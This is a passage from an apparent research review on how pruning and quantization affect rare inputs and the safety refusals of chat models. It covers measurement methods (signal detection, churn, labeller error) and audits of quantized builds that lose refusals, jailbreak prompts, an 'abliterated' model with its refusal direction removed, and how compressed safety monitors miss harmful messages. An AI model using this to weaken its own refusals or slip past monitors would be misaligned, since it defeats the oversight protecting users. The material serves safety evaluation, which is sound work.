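Some of what the title calls forgetting is therefore a switch between two defensible answers. If a photograph shows a canoe and a paddle, and the official label is "canoe", a network that switches to "paddle" is marked wrong even though it hasn't become worse at recognizing objects. The changed answers on the crab pictures are closer to a real loss. They fit the margin explanation from the theory of unequal loss, because similar classes tend to get similar scores.

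Pruning also reduced accuracy more on altered photographs than on clean ones. At 90 per cent sparsity, accuracy fell by about 5 per cent of its original value on clean photographs, by 8 per cent on brightened ones and by 40 per cent on ones with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. On a set of 7,500 photographs chosen to fool classifiers, accuracy fell by 60 per cent of its original value, but this was a drop of only about half a percentage point because the original networks classified just 0.89 per cent of them correctly.

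Most ImageNet classes have similar numbers of training pictures, so these results mainly concern difficulty. Testing rarity requires a dataset in which some groups are much smaller than others.

### Faces and diseases

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested whether compression does more harm on rare inputs, using the CelebA face dataset. Blond women make up 14 per cent of its training pictures and blond men only 0.85 per cent. Pruning 95 per cent of the model's weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent.

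| Error | Uncompressed | 95% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Men without blond hair labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Women without blond hair labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.39% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% |

The paper emphasises the first row, men without blond hair, whose error rate rose by 49.5 per cent of its original value, against 6.3 per cent for women. But that rise is less than half a percentage point, and these men are a common group, making up more than a third of the faces. Blond men are the rare group, and whether they fared worse than blond women depends on the measure. The share the networks missed rose by 5.3 percentage points for blond men and 7.7 for blond women. But of those they had recognised before, the networks lost 14 per cent of the men and 9.5 per cent of the women. The men's loss is smaller in percentage points because the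 networks recognised a much smaller share of them to begin with.

Other CelebA figures may be unreliable. The 2020 paper gives the same error rates for young and older women as for all young and all older people, presumably because of a copying mistake. In the 2019 paper, 16.17 per cent of the test pictures are exemplars at 90 per cent sparsity, and the uncompressed networks classify about 50 per cent of them correctly. Errors on the exemplars alone would then come to about 8 per cent of the test set, but these networks misclassified only about 5 per cent of it.

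Medical images provide better evidence about the effect of rarity. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) pruned chest X-ray classifiers and found that average performance didn't fall significantly until 60 or 65 per cent of the weights were removed. Performance generally fell earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, and fell further at high sparsity.

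Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, repeated the test with four pruning methods and two network designs, and added a dataset of skin lesions. Their X-ray training set contains 44,625 images with no finding and only 88 of pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest). For each disease, they recorded the sparsity at which average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks true cases above others, first fell by a fifth. Common diseases generally withstood more pruning under all four methods. One method removed weights at random, so the pattern doesn't depend on a pruning rule that targets the weights rare diseases need.

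Noise may explain part of this result. The rarest class in the X-ray test set has 55 images, so its score fluctuates more and is more likely to cross the one-fifth threshold early by chance. Khalid and colleagues also compared the losses at 95 per cent sparsity, without using a threshold, and scores for rarer diseases again generally fell more.

### Translation and multilingual models

The first work on language seemed to show the same pattern. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) trained small models to translate English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German, and pruned them during training. Up to 80 per cent sparsity, the models kept at least 95 per cent of their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Above that level, their scores fell more on randomly chosen sentences than on a test set of frequent ones, and the paper concludes that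 pruning disproportionately harms the translation of infrequent sentences.

The detailed results for German at 90 per cent sparsity are mixed. In the test set of frequent sentences, those with the least typical words lost 1.96 BLEU points and those with the most typical words lost 0.51. In the random test set, sentences with the least typical words gained 0.73 points and those with the most typical words lost 0.61. Human raters had no clear preference between pruned and unpruned translations.

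Ahia and colleagues suggest that pruning stops a model from memorising oddities in a small training set. On the least typical training sentences, the unpruned model had a BLEU score of 62.04 and the pruned model 24.93, but the two did about equally well on new sentences of that kind. When training data was limited, the pruned models translated unfamiliar kinds of text better than the unpruned ones. These models were pruned before training ended, so the result may not carry over to pruning a finished model.

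*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) examined the same question for quantization. Simple 4-bit quantization of a model with 103 billion weights lowered automatic scores by 0.7 per cent for languages in Latin script and 1.9 per cent for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Finer scales reduced these losses to 0.4 and 0.7 per cent, even though this build used GPTQ with only English calibration text. Including mathematics problems in the average widened the gap again, with losses of 0.4 and 1.4 per cent.

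The evidence for a link to rarity is indirect because the developers had not released the training mixture. The researchers instead used the amount of text per language in a public web collection as a stand-in. Loss correlated with that amount, but across only nine languages, none of which is truly scarce online.

"How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?" is best known for comparing a 1.7 per cent fall in Japanese automatic scores with a 16.0 per cent fall in human ratings. The two numbers are on different scales, and the second means that raters preferred the 4-bit build's answer 42 per cent of the time, when equal quality would give 50. With 150 prompts, chance alone could easily move the 16.0 figure by 8 points. On the same scale, human raters gave an 8-bit build +7.4 for Japanese and −12.0 for Korean, although its automatic scores had barely changed. Human ratings of the 4-bit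 build were also about the same for languages in Latin script, which averaged −10.6, and for the others, which averaged −10.3.

*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) examines GGUF quantizers that use a sample text to determine which weights get more bits. It reports that using an English sample did not disproportionately reduce performance in other languages.

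### Predictable text loses most

Chang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the rare-input claim for quantized language models. Different quantization methods did the most damage to largely the same web documents. For any two methods, an average of 51 per cent of the documents in either method's worst-affected tenth were in both, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. These documents covered all 24 topics in a standard classification, and no topic made up more than 12 per cent of them.

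The researchers called a document long-tail if the uncompressed Llama3-70B predicted it poorly, with a loss of at least 4 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token. Quantizing the model to 3 bits with AWQ raised the loss by an average of 0.14 nats on these documents and 0.67 nats on documents the original predicted very well, with a loss of at most 1 nat. A rise of 0.14 nats cuts the probability of each correct token by 13 per cent, while a rise of 0.67 roughly halves it. With GPTQ, the loss rose by 0.30 nats on the long-tail documents and 1.00 on the well-predicted ones.

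Their perplexity figures imply an average rise in loss of about 0.16 nats with AWQ and 0.30 with GPTQ across all 10,000 documents. Quantization therefore worsened predictions about as much on long-tail text as on ordinary text, and several times more on highly predictable text.

"Long-tail" here means hard for the model to predict, not necessarily rare in the training data. There may also be a floor effect, because at a loss of 4 nats the model gives the correct token a probability of about 2 per cent and so has little skill to lose on such text. The model's accuracy on predictable documents may depend on precise knowledge of particular wording, which rounding can degrade.

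### Why small residuals go with large errors

The same paper proposes a mechanism involving the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Documents with a small residual stream in the original model's last layers had the largest quantization errors, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.83 for individual 3-bit builds. This is surprising at first, because rounding errors do more damage when activations are large.

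A step called RMSNorm explains this. It rescales the residual stream, a list of numbers, before the next block of weights uses it. RMSNorm divides every number by the root mean square of the list, then multiplies each position by a learned factor. In the last layers, the positions with the largest values often have very small factors.

Suppose two residuals are (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), and the learned factors are 0.1 for the first position and 1 for the others. The residuals' root mean squares are 5.07 and 1.32. RMSNorm divides each residual by its root mean square and multiplies by the factors, which gives roughly (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76). The second residual was about a quarter the size of the first but is now over three times larger, so it amplifies the rounding errors in the next weights more. Chang and colleagues propose that this happens in layer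 after layer and that the errors accumulate.

Two interventions support the idea that errors accumulate across layers. One tested the last layers, which badly affected documents depend on heavily to settle the prediction. Restoring the last seven layers of a 3-bit, 12-billion-weight Mistral model to 16 bits removed only about a fifth of the perplexity that compression had added on these documents. Perplexity fell from 8.67 to 8.05, against 5.60 for the original model. The late layers had precise weights but still received inaccurate activations from earlier ones.

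They then kept the 3-bit weights and copied activations from the original model into the upper half of the compressed one. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, lowered perplexity to 6.05. Replacing only the outputs of the gates, the part of each block that controls how much information passes, gave 6.13, and replacing the attention outputs gave 7.61. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, correcting the activations entering the gates helped far more than restoring the gates' weights to 16 bits, so the weights themselves weren't the main problem.

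### Rare facts and rare words

Factual questions allow a more direct measure of rarity. Chang and colleagues used PopQA, which has 14,000 questions about people, places and works, each with a popularity score for its subject. When they quantized the Mistral model to 3 bits, accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent on subjects of medium to fairly high popularity, and fell least on the most obscure and most famous subjects.

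A floor effect may hide how much accuracy a model loses on obscure subjects. A model that answers 5 per cent of obscure questions correctly can lose at most 5 percentage points. If it drops to 3 per cent, it has lost only 2 points, but that is 40 per cent of its original accuracy. A drop from 50 to 38 per cent on better-known subjects is six times as large in points but only 24 per cent of the original accuracy. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) therefore compares the share of original accuracy that the model retains for each popularity group.

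The floor effect does not seem to be the whole explanation. According to Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, Wu and colleagues found that three models of 8 or 9 billion weights, tested under eleven compression methods, lost a larger share of their original accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on questions about rare ones. Guesswork could still be masking some of the loss on rare subjects. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person may answer "politician" and sometimes be right, and compression needn't affect that guess.

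Small models handle rare words differently. Singh and colleagues asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words, and also tested 11 of them on 100 common words. They used downloadable GGUF builds, some with as few as 2.6 bits per weight. At the highest precision tested, the models could define 62 to 94 per cent of the rare words, so their scores had room to fall at lower precision.

In models with fewer than 2 billion weights, the most compressed builds lost between 20 and 67 per cent of their correct definitions. The loss was greater for rare words than for common words in all eight of these models, and significantly greater in six. One model with a billion weights had correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song, but at 2.6 bits it called the word a possible misspelling of "dire". It still used "dirge" in fluent but meaningless sentences.

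Most of this damage disappeared in models with more than about 3 billion weights. At the lowest precision, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights lost 66.6 per cent of its definitions, while the one with 7 billion lost 3.6 per cent. At the Q4_K_M setting, every model with at least a billion weights kept its vocabulary essentially intact.

### Where rarity matters

The claim that compression does more harm on rare inputs is reasonably well supported for heavily pruned image classifiers. The medical studies connect the loss to the number of training images, and the effect appears under several pruning methods, though it is much weaker under light pruning. For image classifiers quantized to 8 bits, losses differ modestly between classes that were about equally common in training. This supports a claim about difficult inputs but is little evidence about rare ones.

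The evidence is least settled for pruned language models, because the German translation results are mixed and come from small models pruned during training. The claim mostly fails for language models with at least 7 billion weights quantized to 3 or 4 bits. It holds for rare words in models with fewer than 2 billion weights quantized to about 2.6 bits, which may have had little spare capacity before quantization.

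For image classifiers, difficulty predicts which inputs compression will affect better than rarity does, but Chang and colleagues' results show that this depends on what "difficult" means. Quantization does no special harm to text that a model already predicts poorly, but decisions with small margins tend to flip. Testers looking for the refusals most likely to change would therefore do better to select requests by the original model's margin than by rarity.

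## How a selective loss is measured

Suppose a chat model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests before compression and 80 per cent afterwards. The model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse fewer requests of every kind.

### Lost discriminability and threshold shifts

Signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology, separates these two possibilities. It treats refusal as a comparison between a score and a threshold, with the model refusing when the score is high enough. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two sets of scores overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, discriminability, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. Both follow from H, the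 share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F, the share of harmless ones that it refuses:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,].$$

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A higher c means the model refuses less readily.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
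| Original model | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Build with a threshold shift | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Build with a lost distinction | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

If an operator lowered each build's threshold until it again refused 90 per cent of harmful requests, the build with the threshold shift would refuse about 11 per cent of harmless requests, close to the original's 10 per cent. The build with the lost distinction would refuse 20 per cent.

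A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, may be enough to move the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safety instructions of varying clarity. Replacing vague instructions with explicit ones that included a default for uncertain cases lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ hardly changed (2.36 against 2.41).

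A threshold shift can also look like an improvement. Kaya found that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 per cent of harmful jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 per cent. But it also refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 9.5 per cent. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.44 before quantization and 1.42 after. The values are rough because partial compliance counted as compliance on the harmful prompts and as refusal on the harmless ones. The safety tests that Kadadekar lists include no set of harmless requests, so the large falls in refusal in that study could reflect lost distinctions, threshold shifts or both.

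Small changes in d′ should be treated with some caution. A refusal rate of 100 per cent would make z infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With this correction, z(H) is 2.58 for a model that refuses all of 100 harmful requests and 3.29 for one that refuses all of 1,000. The formula also assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out. If the harmful scores were 1.5 times as spread out as the harmless ones, a change in the threshold alone that cut harmless refusals from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the calculated d′ from 2.56 to 2.68.

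### Churn, net shift and paired tests

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 500 harmful requests to a model and its compressed version. The original refuses 450. The compressed version complies with 40 of those 450 and refuses 15 of the other 50. Churn, the share of requests for which the result changes in either direction, is 55 out of 500, or 11 per cent. The net shift is 25 fewer refusals, a fall of 5 percentage points.

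Churn can be high even when the net shift is close to zero. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al.) compared six quantization schemes on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped between right and wrong. Many wrong answers became right because models tend to have small margins on the questions they get wrong. With one 4-bit scheme, Llama 2 70B changed 5.0 per cent of its right answers on a general-knowledge test and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If a model starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, those rates turn 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong answers. If half of the 53 become right, accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points.

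A small net change in a score often hides many changes in individual responses. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a test and found that the median churn was about five times the median net change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites a study of quantization and social bias in which up to 21 per cent of responses switched between biased and unbiased, while total bias scores changed by less than 2 per cent. Pooling several models can hide changes in the same way. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), the pooled share of safe prompts that models refused rose only from 18.6 to 19.1 per cent at 4 bits, although one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2.

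Counting only the refusals that turn into compliance exaggerates the damage, because compression also produces new refusals. Xu and colleagues report that, with a 4-bit cache, 20.2 per cent of Mistral-7B's refusals on one set of 320 prompts turned into compliance. The refusal rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 per cent, which implies that about 23 refusals disappeared and 16 new ones appeared. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.0 per cent of its original refusals, but its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3 to 76.6 per cent.

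McNemar's test, the usual test for a net shift, uses only the labels that changed. If compression had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials. A split of 30 to 25 has the same number of changes but a p-value of about 0.6. Treating the two refusal rates as if they came from different sets of requests would raise the p-value for the 40–15 split from 0.001 to 0.017.

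A non-significant result doesn't establish that two models behave alike, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons of quantized models are routinely too small. With 500 requests and 11 per cent churn (the share of requests on which the two models' results differ), an evaluator would often miss a true shift of less than about 4 percentage points.

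To support a claim of "negligible degradation", the evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable difference, called an equivalence margin, and show that the true difference is probably smaller. Kaya requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift to lie within 5 points of zero. The interval for the 30–25 split runs from a fall of about 3.4 points to a rise of 1.4, so it meets a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one. At this level of churn, an evaluator would need about 2,400 requests for an 80 per cent chance of meeting a 2-point margin, even if compression had no net effect. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a 3-point margin for programming tasks. Safety may require a stricter margin, because if a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, a 5-point margin would let that rate more than triple.

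### Comparing safety with a matched control

Selective loss is the extra loss on the harmful–harmless distinction, s, compared with a matched control, k, such as tax questions against accounting questions:

$$\text{selective loss}=\big(d'_{s,\text{original}}-d'_{s,\text{build}}\big)-\big(d'_{k,\text{original}}-d'_{k,\text{build}}\big).$$

Suppose both distinctions start at 2.56. The safety distinction falls to 2.12, as in the table above, and the control falls to 2.32. Calculated from unrounded values, the losses are 0.44 and 0.25, so the selective loss is 0.19. The selective loss is harder to measure precisely than either loss alone. If each loss has a standard error of 0.10, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.14.

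Whether a loss looks selective can depend on the choice of control. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B on 300 items from each of several benchmarks. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 4.3 points and compliance with requests to deceive by 11.0. Success fell by 1.0 point on precise instructions and by 8.3 points on ordinary users' requests, which were often vague. The loss of safety looks selective compared with the result on precise instructions, but refusal of harmful requests fell less than success on ordinary requests. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that performance falls more on subtler tasks, which would make difficulty the relevant factor.

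*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* found that flips fall mostly on close decisions, where the original model's margin is small. If 20 per cent of the safety items and 5 per cent of the control items are close, the safety labels could flip nearly four times as often even though compression treats both kinds alike. An evaluator can remove much of this ambiguity by pairing each safety item with a control item that has the same margin. Matching items by how rare they are in the training data is harder, because developers seldom publish that data.

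Kaya calculated a difference of differences for another purpose, to test whether quantization affects disguised harmful requests more than plain ones. All six confidence intervals included zero. Both sets of requests were harmful, so the comparison has no control unrelated to safety.

### Ceilings, floors and incomparable units

If two tasks have different scores before compression, which one appears to lose more can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose refusal of harmful requests falls from 98 to 94 per cent, while accuracy at sorting tax questions falls from 75 to 69 per cent. Tax sorting loses more percentage points, but its error rate rises by only about a quarter, while the rate of failures to refuse triples.

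| Measure of the loss | Harmful requests | Tax questions | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 4 | 6 | Tax |
| Share of original successes lost | 4.1% | 8.0% | Tax |
| Growth in the number of errors | 3 times | 1.24 times | Safety |
| Fall in z | 0.50 | 0.18 | Safety |

Compression could produce all four figures by adding the same noise to both tasks. If the margins on each task follow a normal curve and noise widens that curve by a third, a success rate of 98 per cent falls to about 94 and one of 75 per cent falls to about 69. So the share of successes retained, which helped with the floor effect in the tests of obscure facts, isn't reliable for every comparison. If both tasks start at the same rate, all four measures agree on which lost more.

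A ceiling effect occurs when the test items are too easy to reveal damage. If a test consists of blatant requests, such as plain demands for bomb recipes, the model may refuse them by such wide margins that even doubling the noise flips only a few per cent of its decisions. The compressed model could still have stopped refusing many disguised requests.

Evaluators can also create a floor effect through their choice of items. Rath and Maliakkal pruned three chat models and gave them questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. They selected the questions on which the original model had given no stereotyped answer in five runs, so noise could only add stereotyped answers. After a method called Wanda removed 70 per cent of the weights, the models gave at least one such answer to between 47 and 59 per cent of these questions. A model choosing at random among three options would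 do so on 87 per cent of them in five independent tries. Mistral-7B at 50 per cent sparsity provided stronger evidence, choosing the stereotyped answer 51.9 per cent of the time over all the questions, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

### Rare harms and fixed false-positive rates

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging a monitor that looks for something rare. If 1,000 of 10 million messages are harmful, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.99 per cent accurate. Suppose compression lowers a monitor's recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, from 95 to 90 per cent. The monitor then misses 100 harmful messages instead of 50, but its accuracy falls by only 0.0005 percentage points.

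A monitor could reach 100 per cent recall by flagging every message, so evaluators often fix the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags, and measure recall at that rate. In this example, a rate of 1 per cent means about 100,000 false flags, so an operator might need 0.1 per cent or less.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports results for two guard models with similar F1 scores, 82.9 and about 82. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, one model caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items and the other caught 10.1 per cent.

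Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the monitor ranks messages. If compression halves every score, the evaluator can halve the threshold and get the same recall. But an operator who keeps the old threshold will miss more harmful messages, possibly many more. A test should therefore report results at both the old threshold and one reset for the compressed build.

Rare categories of harm also need more examples than most tests contain. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sorted 876 harmful prompts into 12 categories, and the self-harm category had only 15. With 15 prompts, one changed label moves the category's measured rate by 6.7 percentage points, and even a monitor that catches all 15 could plausibly have a true miss rate of 18 per cent. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 prompts with no misses. Detecting a fall in recall from 95 to 90 per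 cent takes roughly 220 prompts in a paired test, assuming that few labels change in the other direction. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 220 real examples means searching about 2.2 million messages.

Measuring the false-positive rate also requires a large sample, because at a rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 harmless messages produce only about one false flag. Testing many categories creates the opposite risk, that chance variation will look like damage. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will be significant even if nothing has changed.

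### Errors from the labeller

The simplest way to label replies is to search for set phrases. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it has fewer than 50 characters. This rule would count "I can't stress enough how easy this is" as a refusal, and would miss a refusal of 50 or more characters that contains none of the phrases.

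Such errors matter most when they differ between the original and the build. If a labeller gets 10 per cent of both refusals and compliant replies wrong, a true fall in refusal from 90 to 80 per cent will look like one from 82 to 74, too small but in the right direction. But if both models refuse 90 per cent of requests, and the phrase list catches 95 per cent of the original's refusals and 90 per cent of the build's, the measured rate will fall from 85.5 to 81 per cent although the true rate is the same. This is a realistic risk, because Kadadekar found that builds with large losses of refusal also tended to open their replies in more varied ways. That study flags any build for which phrase matching and a model judge give refusal rates at least 20 points apart.

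A model judge reads the whole reply and can recognise unfamiliar wording. The choice between a judge and text matching can matter a great deal. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, a judge passed 949 of 2,250 dialogues that strict text matching had failed, and failed 67 that text matching had passed. Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1 per cent of replies when choosing between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. One judge gave different labels to identical replies on 9 of 154 prompts for one model and 1 of 643 for another. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 items. It agreed with the first on 89.9 per cent of them, and every build classed as having a hidden loss of refusal kept that classification.

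Truncated replies are harder to judge. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and 85 per cent of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build reached that limit. Many began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then broke off. The build's rise in harmful replies was 6.2 points by the model judge's labels and 19.4 points by human labels, with a confidence interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the human figure. The judge's labels differed from the human ones on 27.9 per cent of truncated replies and 12.9 per cent of complete ones. Kaya was the only human labeller, so the human figure is also uncertain.

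Compression can also produce replies that are neither refusals nor useful help. In Agnihotri and colleagues' 4-bit build of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent, but a check for repeated phrases marked 42 per cent of its replies as incoherent. Since 77.6 and 42 add up to 119.6, at least 19.6 per cent of replies must have been counted as compliant and also marked incoherent, which is nearly as large as the 20.9-point rise. Kaya uses a separate label for incoherent replies, so they are not counted as compliance.

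A chat model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. Larsen ran each of the 876 prompts 20 times on four models, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Between 18 and 28 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1.

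Churn therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. In Kaya's sampled runs, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9 per cent of prompts, compared with 19.4 per cent for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build. Nearly all of the churn between the original and the 4-bit build would have occurred without quantization. Kaya's main comparisons avoid random sampling and use an 8-bit build as the baseline.

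The judge may also be a compressed model. Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B, from the same family as one of the models under test, and the second judge was quantized too. Shewale and colleagues found that simple 4-bit rounding reduced the average margin in all seven reward models they examined, so a quantized judge may be less reliable on borderline replies. Using the same judge at the same precision for the original and the compressed build at least prevents a change of judge from being mistaken for an effect of compression. Human labelling can then focus on the most informative replies. For the main test, Kaya labelled every pair of replies to which the judge had given different verdicts, plus a random sample of the other pairs, and weighted the results to represent all the prompts.

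## Audits of refusal in quantized chat models

The most direct evidence about how quantization affects refusal comes from audits. Auditors send harmful requests to a model and to quantized versions of it, then compare how many each refuses. The results range from almost no change to a loss of about 95 per cent of a model's refusals, by one count. Some of the disagreement comes from how the auditors set up their comparisons.

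In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested three language models under five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. Models quantized to 4 bits scored about as well as the originals, and moderate quantization raised some scores for ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness clearly declined, but ordinary performance tests did not reveal the decline.

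Moderate quantization may have looked benign partly because of the outcomes measured. None of the eight outcomes was simply the share of harmful requests that a chat model refuses, and a quantized model can keep a good toxicity score while politely giving dangerous instructions. Later audits count refusals or unsafe replies directly. Those described here concern quantized weights, although Xu and colleagues found that quantizing the key-value cache can also remove refusals.

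### No method is safest for every model

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared several quantizers on Llama 3.1 8B, which had safety training, and Mistral 7B, which they describe as unaligned. They used AWQ; QUIK, which leaves the most influential parts of the weights unrounded; and QuIP# and AQLM, which encode groups of weights together.

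The researchers suspected that existing safety questions were too easy to reveal differences between modern models, so they had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to decline each English question in an older set, XSafety. They kept the questions that scored above 50 per cent, then removed poorly written ones by hand, which left 1,067. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the 16-bit model to the 4-bit builds. Factual accuracy is the share of answers that contained the correct fact when the model was given one relevant text and two distracting ones.

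| 4-bit method | Llama: safe replies | Llama: factual accuracy | Mistral: safe replies | Mistral: factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | −3.6 | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1.0 |
| QUIK | +0.2 | −2.9 | −8.4 | −19.9 |
| QuIP# | −8.6 | −1.8 | −5.3 | −2.0 |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. A later version of the study covered 66 quantized variants and six methods, and again no method was consistently best.

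General damage to the model could explain the QUIK result on Mistral, because factual accuracy fell even further than safety. The damage from QuIP# on Llama looks more selective, because safety fell by a similar amount but factual accuracy hardly fell. But the quantized Llama also dropped from 73.9 to 63.3 per cent on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, so it had lost some ability that the factual questions didn't measure.

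SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal, because a model can pick the safe answer on the benchmark and still comply with a harmful request. Kharinaev and colleagues included an "abliterated" Llama, a copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction. Its replies to the hard questions were safe 63.3 per cent of the time, against 93.1 per cent for the original, yet both models averaged 73.9 per cent on SafetyBench.

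Question difficulty also mattered. Llama's AWQ build lost 0.6 points on XSafety and 3.6 on the harder set. The larger loss follows from the margin argument if the harder questions have smaller margins, but nobody measured the margins here.

These figures come from a model judge, Gemma 2 27B, which agreed with human labels 92 per cent of the time. Five linguists had labelled the replies of four Llama versions, and their labels give a more precise picture of the 2-bit QuIP# build. Its safe replies fell from 90.6 to 78.8 per cent, but unsafe replies rose only from 7.4 to 13.5 per cent. Gibberish or repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent, which accounts for nearly half of the fall in safe replies.

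### Builds with good text scores and fewer refusals

Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized version's ordinary output still looks good. The audit covers 51 versions of six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty use GGUF formats at 2 to 16 bits, five use AWQ at 4 bits, and six use GPTQ at 4 bits. The 51 include a baseline for each model, which is the 16-bit version for the four smaller models and the 8-bit version for the two larger ones.

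Each version received 220 harmful prompts, of which 100 were plain requests and 120 were jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Each version also did ordinary tasks such as summarising and writing code. The main quality score was BERTScore, which measures how close a reply is in meaning to a reference text.

Kadadekar classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its BERTScore fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 compressed builds met this definition. Another build narrowly missed it because its BERTScore fell by 2.1 points.

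| Model | Build | BERTScore | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
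| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on this list, compared with three of the 34 compressed GGUF builds. Those three all use 2 or 3 bits. At Q4_K_M, the popular 4-bit GGUF setting, no build's refusal rate, as scored by a model judge, changed by more than 2.7 points.

The refusal column comes from phrase matching, which can give quite different results from the judge. *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from the Banterhearts research project on language-model performance, describes the same 51 versions in more detail. By phrase matching, the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.0 points of refusal while its BERTScore fell by 0.9. These changes put the build right on the threshold for a hidden danger, although Kadadekar doesn't list it as one. The judge's 2.7-point limit for Q4_K_M implies that most of the lost refusals were still refusals,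 but worded differently.

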